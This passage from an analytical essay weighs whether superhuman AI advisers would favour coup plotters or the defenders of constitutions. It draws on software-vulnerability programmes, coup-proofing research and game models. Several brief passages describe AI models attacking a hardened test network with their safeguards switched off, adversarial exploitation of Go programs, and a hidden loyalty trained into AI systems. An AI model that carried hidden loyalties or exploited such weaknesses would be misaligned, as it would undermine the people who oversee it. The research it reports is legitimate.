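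Defenders also have to close a gap after finding it, a step missing from the software model, in which a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. A legislature that finds a gap in an emergency-powers law still has to pass a bill, perhaps over the veto of the president who benefits from the gap, and amending a constitution is usually harder. The Belfer Center article points out that governments have no way of coping with an AI that finds hundreds of loopholes in existing laws. Proposing a repair also reveals the gap, so attackers can exploit it before the repair takes effect. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, notes that AI can work out how to attack software from the update that fixes it. A software company can at least release the fix when it reveals the flaw, but a bill may spend months in committee.

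Some weak points can't be closed. Somebody has to command the army, and the defenders can only watch whoever it is. Notes on the blog tecunningham distinguish weak points like this from ones that defenders can fix. When defenders can fix the weak points they find, better searching on both sides eventually helps them, because the weak points run out. But better searching helps the attackers if defenders can only watch the weak points and have limited attention. Suppose the defenders can watch four. If both sides know of the same three, the defenders can watch them all, but if both sides learn of ten, six are unwatched. AI could make watching much easier, though a government that can monitor every officer and official could also use that ability in a self-coup.

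Whether defenders have the advantage in a particular contest depends on who enforces the rules. A clear ban on a third term protects a constitution as long as judges and election officials apply it. If the president has already replaced them, clearer wording won't protect it. Equally good advice for both sides is therefore more likely to help defenders before a leader has captured the courts than afterwards.

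The condition about aggregative success fits a military coup fairly well, since capturing one broadcaster may convince the rest of the army that the plotters have won. In a self-coup, the leader has to get past many checks, so a single gap is less dangerous. However, a leader can take control of the state through a long series of small gains, none of which looks like a successful attack. A slow self-coup can therefore violate the model's assumption that an attack that fails everywhere also fails overall.

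Offensive-then-defensive scaling therefore seems most likely for narrow procedures, such as counting votes or authorising orders to the capital's guards. These have few weak points, and the people responsible for them can change the rules quickly. Such scaling seems least likely for commanders' loyalty and the use of broad emergency powers.

Even where the pattern holds, it is hard to tell whether equal advice would help attackers or defenders in a given country. In the software model, attackers have 1.6 exploitable flaws on average whether each side's effort is 2 or 8. A small increase on both sides would help the attackers in one case and the defenders in the other, so counting the current flaws wouldn't show which side would benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that AI development can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably.

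The scaling result also covers only one of the three ways Garfinkel and Dafoe expect technology to affect a conflict. Technology can increase what both sides invest, change how well a given investment works, or create a new kind of conflict. Better advice for existing factions mostly does the first. Replacing human soldiers with machines that obey one person would change the contest itself, so the old curve would no longer apply.

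### The advantage of moving first

A side may also gain simply by acting before its rival. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this advantage separately and leave it out of their models. Acting first does not necessarily favour plotters. A general who expects to be arrested has a reason to move his troops early, and a president who expects a coup has a reason to arrest the general before he can act.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, study this with a model of two equally strong states, in which the attacker is whichever strikes first. If the attacker has arms A and the other side has D, the attacker's chance of winning is

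fA / (fA + D)

The advantage of striking first is f. With equal arms, the attacker wins half the time if f is 1 and three-quarters of the time if f is 3. When f is below 1, waiting is better. The simplest version of the model has four possible outcomes.

| | Attacking a peaceful rival is better than peace | Peace is better |
|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps | Both attack | Both keep the peace, or both attack out of fear |
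| Waiting helps | One attacks and the other waits for it | Both keep the peace |

The top right case is the most worrying for rivals who would both prefer peace. Each attacks only because it expects the other to attack. Good advisers could show both sides that neither wants to fight, but they would also tell each client how badly it would do if it waited and the other side attacked.

In the fuller versions of the model, the states also choose how much to spend on arms. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage of striking first grows, each state needs more arms to keep the peace, until no amount it can afford is enough. Bressler and colleagues find that the states are worst off when the advantage of striking first is intermediate, rather than when it is greatest.

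The next table shows why. In the model, the states have equal arms, and a war is a series of campaigns, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(1 + f).

| Advantage of striking first (f) | Attacker wins the war | Effect of 1% more arms on the attacker's chance | Each campaign ends in stalemate | Average number of campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.09 points | 90% | 10 |
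| 1 | 50% | 0.25 points | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09 points | 10% | 1.1 |

Extra arms make the most difference when striking first matters little, so that is when states that expect a war spend the most on arms. When striking first is a huge advantage, they spend less, and the war is usually over after one campaign. Wars would last longest in the top row, but the defender's advantage there is usually enough to prevent them.

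The finding that a strong first-strike advantage is better than a moderate one doesn't apply to constitutions. States in the model benefit from a quick war partly because the winner takes over the loser and no longer needs arms. Within a country, that result would be a successful coup. Bressler and colleagues leave personal freedom out of their measure of welfare, and they warn that a bad regime may be harder to remove once it has no rivals. The drawbacks of the middle ground do still apply, since factions that are roughly safe from each other could spend heavily to stay that way, and any fight between them could be long.

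Equal advice would probably strengthen the first-move advantage if it made plots faster to prepare. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that faster preparation gives defenders less warning, even if the defenders speed up more than the attackers do. But a plot can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Even if an adviser writes the plan in minutes, a general may still need months to find out which colonels he can trust.

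The law also limits who can use the advantage. Plotters can choose their moment, while defenders who arrest people on suspicion may be breaking the constitution they want to protect. Defenders can reduce the advantage by slowing everyone down. Lohn gives the examples of locking an account after several wrong passwords and requiring human approval for risky actions on a computer network. A rule that troops can't enter the capital without the consent of a second, independent authority would work similarly. It would delay the defenders too, but a side that doesn't intend to strike first has less to lose from waiting.

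## Do stronger defenders really run out of gaps to close?

In the saturation model, better searching on both sides eventually favours the defenders, because the flaws run out. Software is the best place to check this, since attackers and defenders there already have strong AI and some software makers publish how many flaws they fix. During 2026 defenders found flaws far faster than before but fell well behind in fixing them, and there was no clear sign that the flaws were running out.

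### Hundreds of old flaws in one browser

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. It wanted the makers of important software to repair it before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, reports that the organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Several found flaws over ten times as fast as before.

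Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given one of the most detailed accounts. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. One flaw fixed in this period was 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

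Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*) and that defenders could now find them all. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla predicts that defenders have a chance to "win, decisively". This is the saturation argument applied to a browser. Mozilla also conceded that it had not yet found every flaw.

By November a newer OpenAI model had found another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, as reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Security repairs took up 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

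The drop from 271 to 81 is weak evidence of a shrinking supply, because the two searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of effort. A better way to estimate how many flaws remain is the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same program separately. The first finds 100 flaws and the second finds 60, including 30 that the first team also found. Since the first team found half of the second team's flaws, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That makes about 200 in total. The two teams have found 130 of them, so about 70 remain undiscovered.

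Nobody can do this calculation for Firefox from the published figures, because Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws in April and later searches could find only what was left. The method also assumes that the two searches are independent. If two AI models had the same blind spots, their lists would overlap too much and the program would seem safer than it was. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of published flaws are a poor guide too, because companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves.

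### Repairs fall behind

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
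| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May they had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or one in seven. The two figures cover different mixes of flaws, but they don't suggest that repairs were catching up. Anthropic explains that people have to check each finding, write a report and design a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

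Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the programme critically. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher total, which rose from 421 in September to 629 in November. Even on that count, the models flagged about 57 possible flaws for every repair.

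Many of the unrepaired flaws probably matter little. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from a related Anthropic service did not describe security flaws and that six others were minor. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but somebody still has to identify the dangerous flaws.

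Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own software repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the companies not having to go through volunteers.

A repair doesn't protect users until they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla has released new versions faster since September. The industry conventionally keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days while maintainers repair it, and Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes'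 *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That would put more pressure on maintainers who already can't keep up.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricted access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get a similar model. Companies can monitor how people use a closed model and cut off those who misuse it, but they can't do this with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

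Six or seven months before that estimate was March or April, about when Project Glasswing began. The defenders' head start may therefore have been nearly over when only one in eight of the reported open-source flaws had been fixed. The comparison is rough, because an open model could match an earlier closed model's average ability without matching Mythos Preview at every task.

The lag may also change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap in 2026 than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but warned that this didn't show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Uren (2026) argued in a June Lawfare newsletter that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That seems too strong, since Mozilla used the first month to repair hundreds of flaws. The lag of a few months was much less useful to a volunteer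 project with a long queue.

### An attack on a hardened network

The strongest recent evidence favouring attackers comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an easier simulated network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

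Three conditions helped the attackers in the December test. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Real targets can also be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, and none in the hardest category.

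The December result shows that careful hardening can leave gaps that a strong model will find, but not what would happen if the defenders had used an equally strong model first, or had one watching the network during the attack. To test symmetric access, researchers could give the defenders GPT-6.2 Astra for a month, let them fix the gaps it found, and then have another copy attack. If the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the defenders' search time increased, that would be good evidence for saturation.

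### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs have faced a similar test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes an attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far above human level. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones arranged in a ring. KataGo treated such a group as safe until the attacker had surrounded it and was about to capture it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

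*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) examines three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-made examples of the ring positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a second program in repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third with a different type of neural network. These measures stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the first program, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third, mostly with variations on the same ring.

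Those win rates are for programs from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how today's would do. More importantly, the defenders failed because they had trained on particular examples of a weakness, and the attackers found other examples. Mozilla had more success by changing its design. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's protective barriers by altering certain shared objects in its code, so Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of repairing each case. When Mozilla later used AI models to search for flaws, it saw in its logs that they had tried this route many times and failed.

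The Go attackers could also practise against an exact copy of their target. Plotters might have the same opportunity if both sides can use the same models. If the legislature consults a model that anybody can use, a general's advisers can ask that model how it would respond to each possible move and look for one that it consistently misjudges. The legislature can rehearse against the general's adviser in the same way, but it has to find the misjudged move before he uses it. If the legislature also consults several different models, or people who know the army well, they are less likely to all misjudge the same move.

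### Does the balance ever shift for long?

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence, because defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but governments responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass, and there was no lasting wave of assassinations. On this view, when a cheap new weapon threatens something valuable, the owner has a strong reason to pay for protection, so the damage can't greatly exceed the cost of the best defence. Attackers also have to prepare for rivals who copy their weapons. As evidence, Tabarrok cites death rates in war, which show no clear trend over several centuries of enormous technological change.

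*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance because strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better measure, and the long-run trend in territory has favoured powerful states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land. The essay also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier, although one commenter suggests this is because modern wars involve more of the world at once.

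The reply's strongest point is that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if the conqueror's weapons become obsolete a generation later, and an attacker who knows their advantage won't last has a reason to hurry.

The two arguments are compatible, and which one matters more depends on whether the loser gets another chance. Firefox fits Tabarrok's account fairly well. Its makers responded to a new danger by spending more on defence, and a user whose browser was attacked last month can install a safer one this month. A constitution is more like the conquered country. If plotters succeed in the few months they have the better adviser, they may control the courts and the army by the time the defenders catch up.

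### Repairing institutions

Judging by the 2026 figures, an institution with a superhuman adviser would probably soon know of more weaknesses than it could repair. A legislature might receive a list of 5,000 possible loopholes in its own laws, and its members would have to decide which were real, which were dangerous and which to debate in the limited time they had. They could quickly repair some, such as flaws in voting procedures, which a parliament usually controls much as the companies controlled their own code. But a head start of six or seven months would seldom be enough to amend a constitution.

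Changes that block a whole class of abuses would therefore be worth more than a long series of small corrections. For instance, a rule that every emergency power expires after 30 days unless the legislature renews it would limit many abuses, including some that no adviser had thought of. Separate layers of protection also help while repairs are under way. Mozilla says a single serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several barriers in turn.

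Unlike ordinary software, institutions can be defended by people using their judgement. A program with a flaw will carry out an attacker's instructions exactly as written. Even before the rules are amended, a judge can reject a reading of the law that nobody foresaw, and an officer can refuse an order that is technically valid but plainly part of a coup.

That protection depends on people continuing to make the decisions. If courts and ministries handed those decisions to AI systems, they could correct known errors everywhere within hours, which no human institution can do. But if plotters could get a copy of the system, they could practise attacking it in private, as the Go attackers did with KataGo.

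## Have rulers managed to close the gaps that coups exploit?

Autocrats who fear a coup have strong reasons to search their own regimes for weak points, and unlike a legislature or a volunteer software project, they can often close a gap by decree. Their methods, known as *coup-proofing*, include creating rival armed forces, appointing loyal officers and monitoring the others. If any defenders could close every gap, these rulers should have come closest to doing so.

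### The record since 1950

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as any illegal and overt move by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The working paper *Coups and regimes* tabulates a later version of the same data. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* gives totals from a separate database, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes some events that Powell and Thyne rejected.

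| Source | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| *Coups and regimes* | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Deccan Chronicle | 1946–2025 | 601 | 299 | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The average country has faced about one coup attempt every 25 years, and attempts have become rarer. The first two rows work out to about 7.5 attempts a year up to 2010 and 2.4 a year from 2011 to 2024, though the second figure is approximate because older entries have been corrected.

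The success rate has not fallen in the same way. Plotters succeeded in 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count 11 successes and five failures in Africa's new run of coups since 2020 (*Coup Contagion?*, allAfrica, December 2025). Soldiers in Niger failed in another attempt on 29 August 2026. Powell and Thyne (2026) have provisionally added it to their data and expect to substantially revise the whole list.

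The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies, or plots discovered before anyone acted, about one for every three attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the plotters' success rate from 54 to 41 per cent. The true number is unknown. Security services may keep some discoveries secret, and governments invent or exaggerate other plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne leave plots out.

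### What the success rate hides

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, because failed plotters risk prison, exile or death. The success rate of attempted coups is therefore a poor measure of how good rulers' defences are.

Suppose that 100 groups of officers want to seize power. Twenty are strong, with a 60 per cent chance of success, and the other 80 are weak, with a 10 per cent chance. If only the strong groups act, there are 20 attempts and, on average, 12 successes. Now suppose that better defences turn ten of the strong groups into weak ones. There are then ten attempts and, on average, six successes. The success rate is still 60 per cent, although the defences have halved the number of successful coups.

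The number of coup attempts is a better guide. It has fallen since the 1960s, which is consistent with rulers having closed many gaps, but officers may also have had less reason to want power or more reason to fear punishment from abroad. Researchers therefore have to compare countries that used particular measures against coups with countries that didn't.

### How the measures work

Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, distinguishes measures that make soldiers less able to carry out a coup from payments, which make them less willing. The most studied measure of the first kind is *counterbalancing*, in which a ruler builds up a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force outside the army's chain of command. An army faction planning a coup then has to consider that these other armed units may not join it.

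To secure loyalty, rulers give important commands to relatives, friends or members of their own ethnic or religious group. They move commanders to new posts before the commanders can build a personal following. Some also stop different branches of the armed forces from training together or talking to each other. Intelligence services watch the officers, and rulers purge those they distrust until any remaining critics are too weak to act. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of coup-proofing in the Middle East is a standard account of these methods. Case studies reviewed by Sudduth suggest that these methods made rulers in Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Yemen less vulnerable to coups over time.

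Payments give officers a reason to be content with their ruler. But a richer army is also better equipped to overthrow him, and statistical studies link higher military spending to a greater chance of a successful coup. Payments are also hard to stop, because an army that expects cuts may stage a coup to prevent them. Officers in an autocracy know little about the ruler's plans, so they may act against cuts he never intended.

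### Does counterbalancing prevent coups?

The most detailed evidence comes from Erica De Bruin, who built a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, so they couldn't show whether counterbalancing had kept them there. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power.

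De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. One likely explanation is that leaders of separate forces rarely meet, so they may find it hard to plan a coup together. Another is that members of a guard may resist a coup because they expect the new government to demote or disband them. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, she examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found the guards' resistance much more important.

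Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, however. A ruler who created a new force was more likely to face an attempt in the following year, probably because regular soldiers resented losing money and status to it. The risk seems to depend on the type of force, since new militias and intelligence services raised it, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. In De Bruin's case studies, militarised police protected the rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba, while a militia failed to protect Mali's president. But a presidential guard also failed in Ghana, so the type of force does not reliably predict the outcome in any one country.

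De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could run the other way. A ruler who senses a coup coming may create a guard in response, in which case the coup attempt would have happened anyway.

Other studies disagree about both coup attempts and their outcomes. The next table compares De Bruin's results with those in Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) and in Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster's 2015 study, as Sudduth summarises them.

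| Study | What it uses to measure counterbalancing | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Security forces outside military command | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force appears | Less likely |
| Powell (2012) | Size of paramilitary forces compared with the army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell (2012) | Number of effective military organisations | None | None |
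| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance among military organisations | Fewest at a middle level | None |

Some of the disagreement must come from measurement, because Jonathan Powell got different results from two measures in the same study. A count of organisations gives a palace guard of a few hundred the same weight as a police army of 50,000. The evidence that counterbalancing makes coup attempts fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them rarer, but neither effect is settled.

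A review of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) is more sceptical. The reviewer co-wrote *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016), which tests the causes of coups with an extreme bounds analysis. This method checks whether a factor still seems to matter when researchers change the other factors in the calculation. The reviewer was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and would like to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success hold when success is measured differently.

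A measure that lowers a ruler's risk of a coup each year may not lower his risk over his whole time in office. Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of falling to one at some point during his time in office stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Longer reigns could explain this. A ruler who faces a 4 per cent risk every year for ten years has a 34 per cent chance of falling to a coup. If he halves the annual risk but stays for twenty years, the chance is still 33 per cent. Plotters in Albrecht's data tended to move either just after a change of leader or when a ruler had stayed so long that his authority was fading.

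### Loyal officers and lost wars

Coup-proofing makes an army worse at fighting. Able subordinates are more useful to a ruler but also more dangerous to him, a problem political scientists call the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. Officers promoted for loyalty have little reason to learn to lead, rotating commanders separates them from troops who know them, and units that never train together can't coordinate in battle.

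Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the usual example of how guarding against coups can weaken an army. He sometimes punished competent officers to keep them from becoming too powerful, and he restricted training and communication among his commanders. The army then performed poorly against Iran and in the Gulf War, and these measures help explain why its equipment helped it so little in 1991. Muammar Gaddafi managed his forces in much the same way, and they did badly against Chad. North Vietnam's leaders worried less about coups and could relax their control over the army. Pilster and Böhmelt found that in wars between 1965 and 1999, the more an attacker had coup-proofed compared with the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each one it killed.

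Rebels can exploit the same weakness. Jonathan Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups raise the risk of civil war. In *Leader survival strategies* (2017), he expects the problem to be worst when a ruler is too afraid of a coup to send his protective forces away from the capital. De Bruin also found that an attempted coup is more likely to grow into a civil war if there is an armed counterweight to fight it. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup attempt two years later led to civil war.

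Niger is an example of how losing a war can revive the threat of a coup. General Abdourahamane Tchiani justified his 2023 coup by citing the elected government's failure to contain jihadist insurgents. He then gave sensitive posts to senior officers with personal ties to him, but the insurgency grew worse, and civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025. The rebels of August 2026 included young soldiers from the south-west, where the army had suffered some of its heaviest losses. Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which military rulers concentrate power, fail to improve security and so lose the support of the soldiers doing the fighting.

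Tchiani had reason to worry about his generals. High-ranking officers were the largest group among coup leaders from 1950 to 2020 (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026, *Coup leaders*). But loyal generals offered little protection against a revolt by their own troops.

### The guard and the man it guards

Presidential guards seem to protect rulers. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had already created a presidential guard. Capture may not explain all of the difference in success, since plotters who are already winning will find it easier to capture the leader.

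A strong guard makes it harder for the rest of the army to carry out a coup, but the ruler has to rely more heavily on the guard and its commander. Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard when he overthrew the president it was supposed to protect. In August 2026 the same guard saved him, with air and ground support from Russia's Africa Corps, according to analysts and diplomats cited by AP (2026). An analyst quoted in RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) said this had left the junta weaker and more dependent on Russia. Presidential guards also helped stop the attempt in Benin in December 2025, but two months earlier the commander of an elite army unit had taken power in Madagascar.

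None of these measures restrains the ruler, and together they give him what he would want for a self-coup: loyal commanders, a personal guard and an intelligence service that watches his rivals. The statistics don't capture this danger, because Powell and Thyne excluded 52 seizures of power by chief executives from their data and De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups. A leader who counterbalanced his army, survived and then abolished elections would therefore count as a success for coup-proofing.

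Failed coups can also help rulers concentrate power in their own hands. The political scientist Joan Timoneda argues that they often have this effect in dictatorships. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the armed forces and the civil service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations.

A self-coup can make a military coup more likely. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, changed the constitution and won a third term in 2020, which many Guineans regarded as a constitutional coup. His special forces overthrew him the next year. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, report that 66 per cent of Africans reject military rule, yet 54 per cent would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. A constitution's defenders therefore have to guard against both the army and the president, and strengthening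 one against the other may only replace one threat with another.

### Can AI be both loyal and able?

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that AI gives autocrats two possible ways out of the loyalty-competence trade-off. It could monitor subordinates so closely that a ruler could risk employing able ones, or it could replace subordinates altogether (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*).

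Monitoring officials already works to some extent, but they can resist it. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Replacing officials with AI is still mostly a plan. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

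Gunitsky and Schneier expect both approaches to create a new weak point. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge their work. The engineers can influence which threats he hears about and how soon. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and eventually sold the throne. Russia already seems to depend on such workers. After IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022, the government exempted tech workers from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

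Most autocracies will also have to rent their AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company turned them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose ministries ran on such models would depend on a foreign government much as Tchiani depends on Russia.

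The argument about engineers is convincing for systems that need them. Gunitsky expects systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher told him that they would soon run themselves. If that researcher is right, the engineers would lose their hold over the ruler, who might then need almost no one's cooperation. The main danger to him would be that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the systems.

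Forethought recommends safeguards for automated armies that resemble counterbalancing. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. Unlike a presidential guard, this arrangement would also restrain the head of state. But human guards resist a coup partly because they fear for their own positions, and military robots would have no such motive. They would resist only if their designers had made them refuse unlawful orders, and this would have to work in every supplier's system.

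### If plotters understand the measures equally well

If plotters had superhuman advisers, coup-proofing measures that work by confusing them would probably weaken the most. Rotation and bans on joint training leave officers unsure whom they can trust. A good adviser could reduce that uncertainty, although it couldn't stop a plotter from revealing the plot.

Counterbalancing should hold up better if De Bruin is right about how it works. A guard who expects to lose his position after a coup has a reason to resist, even if the plotters understand that reason. They could promise to keep him, but nobody could make them honour the promise once they were in power. Better advice might even make counterbalancing more effective by deterring plotters who would otherwise underestimate the resistance they will meet. De Bruin's data suggest that some plotters do underestimate it, because counterbalancing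 defeats coup attempts without making them rarer.

In the earlier example, suppose that the 100 groups judge their chances badly, so that ten of the 20 strong groups act and so do ten of the weak ones. The 20 attempts produce seven successes on average. Then both sides get superhuman advice. The ruler's adviser turns ten strong groups into weak ones, and the plotters' advisers ensure that all the remaining strong groups act and no weak ones do. Ten attempts now produce six successes on average, so the success rate rises from 35 to 60 per cent although fewer coups succeed. If the ruler's adviser had found nothing to fix, there would have been 12 successes, so the result depends on how many gaps the ruler can close.

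Plotters and rulers have learned from the same coups. After the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, officers across the region studied their example, and similar coups succeeded in Iraq in 1958 and later in Yemen, Libya and Sudan. The governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia were watching too, and they survived the plots they uncovered between 1955 and 1969, partly because they were better prepared and partly because the United States and Britain supported them. Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell see this as evidence that coups can spread slowly, as plotters wait until the rewards seem worth the risk and they have the means to act. Naunihal Singh doubts that the recent African coups spread this way. He thinks the plotters draw more on their own countries' histories of military intervention, and that coups cluster because neighbouring countries share problems.

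## Can many separate defenders match one united group of plotters?

A ruler can order his guard, his intelligence service and his loyal generals to follow one plan, but nobody can do the same with the defenders of a constitution, who include judges, party leaders, officers and ordinary citizens. Even if each defender has an adviser as good as the plotters', the defenders as a group may be less well advised, because the plotters' adviser works on a single plan while each defender's adviser works for a client who decides alone whether to take a risk. The weakest-link models leave out this coordination problem.

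### Two reasons to hold back

Suppose a president tries to shut down the constitution, and three institutions could stop him: the legislature, the supreme court and the army. He fails if any two resist. Saving the constitution is worth 10 to each of the three, and an institution that resists successfully gives up 2 of that. An institution that resists alone fails and loses 6 to the president's revenge. The table shows the result for any one of them.

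| How many of the other two resist | This one resists | This one waits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 10 |

Two kinds of outcome are stable. In one, nobody resists, because anyone who resisted alone would lose 6. In the other, exactly two resist. Neither wants to stop, since the coup would then succeed, and the third defender does better by letting them take the risk.

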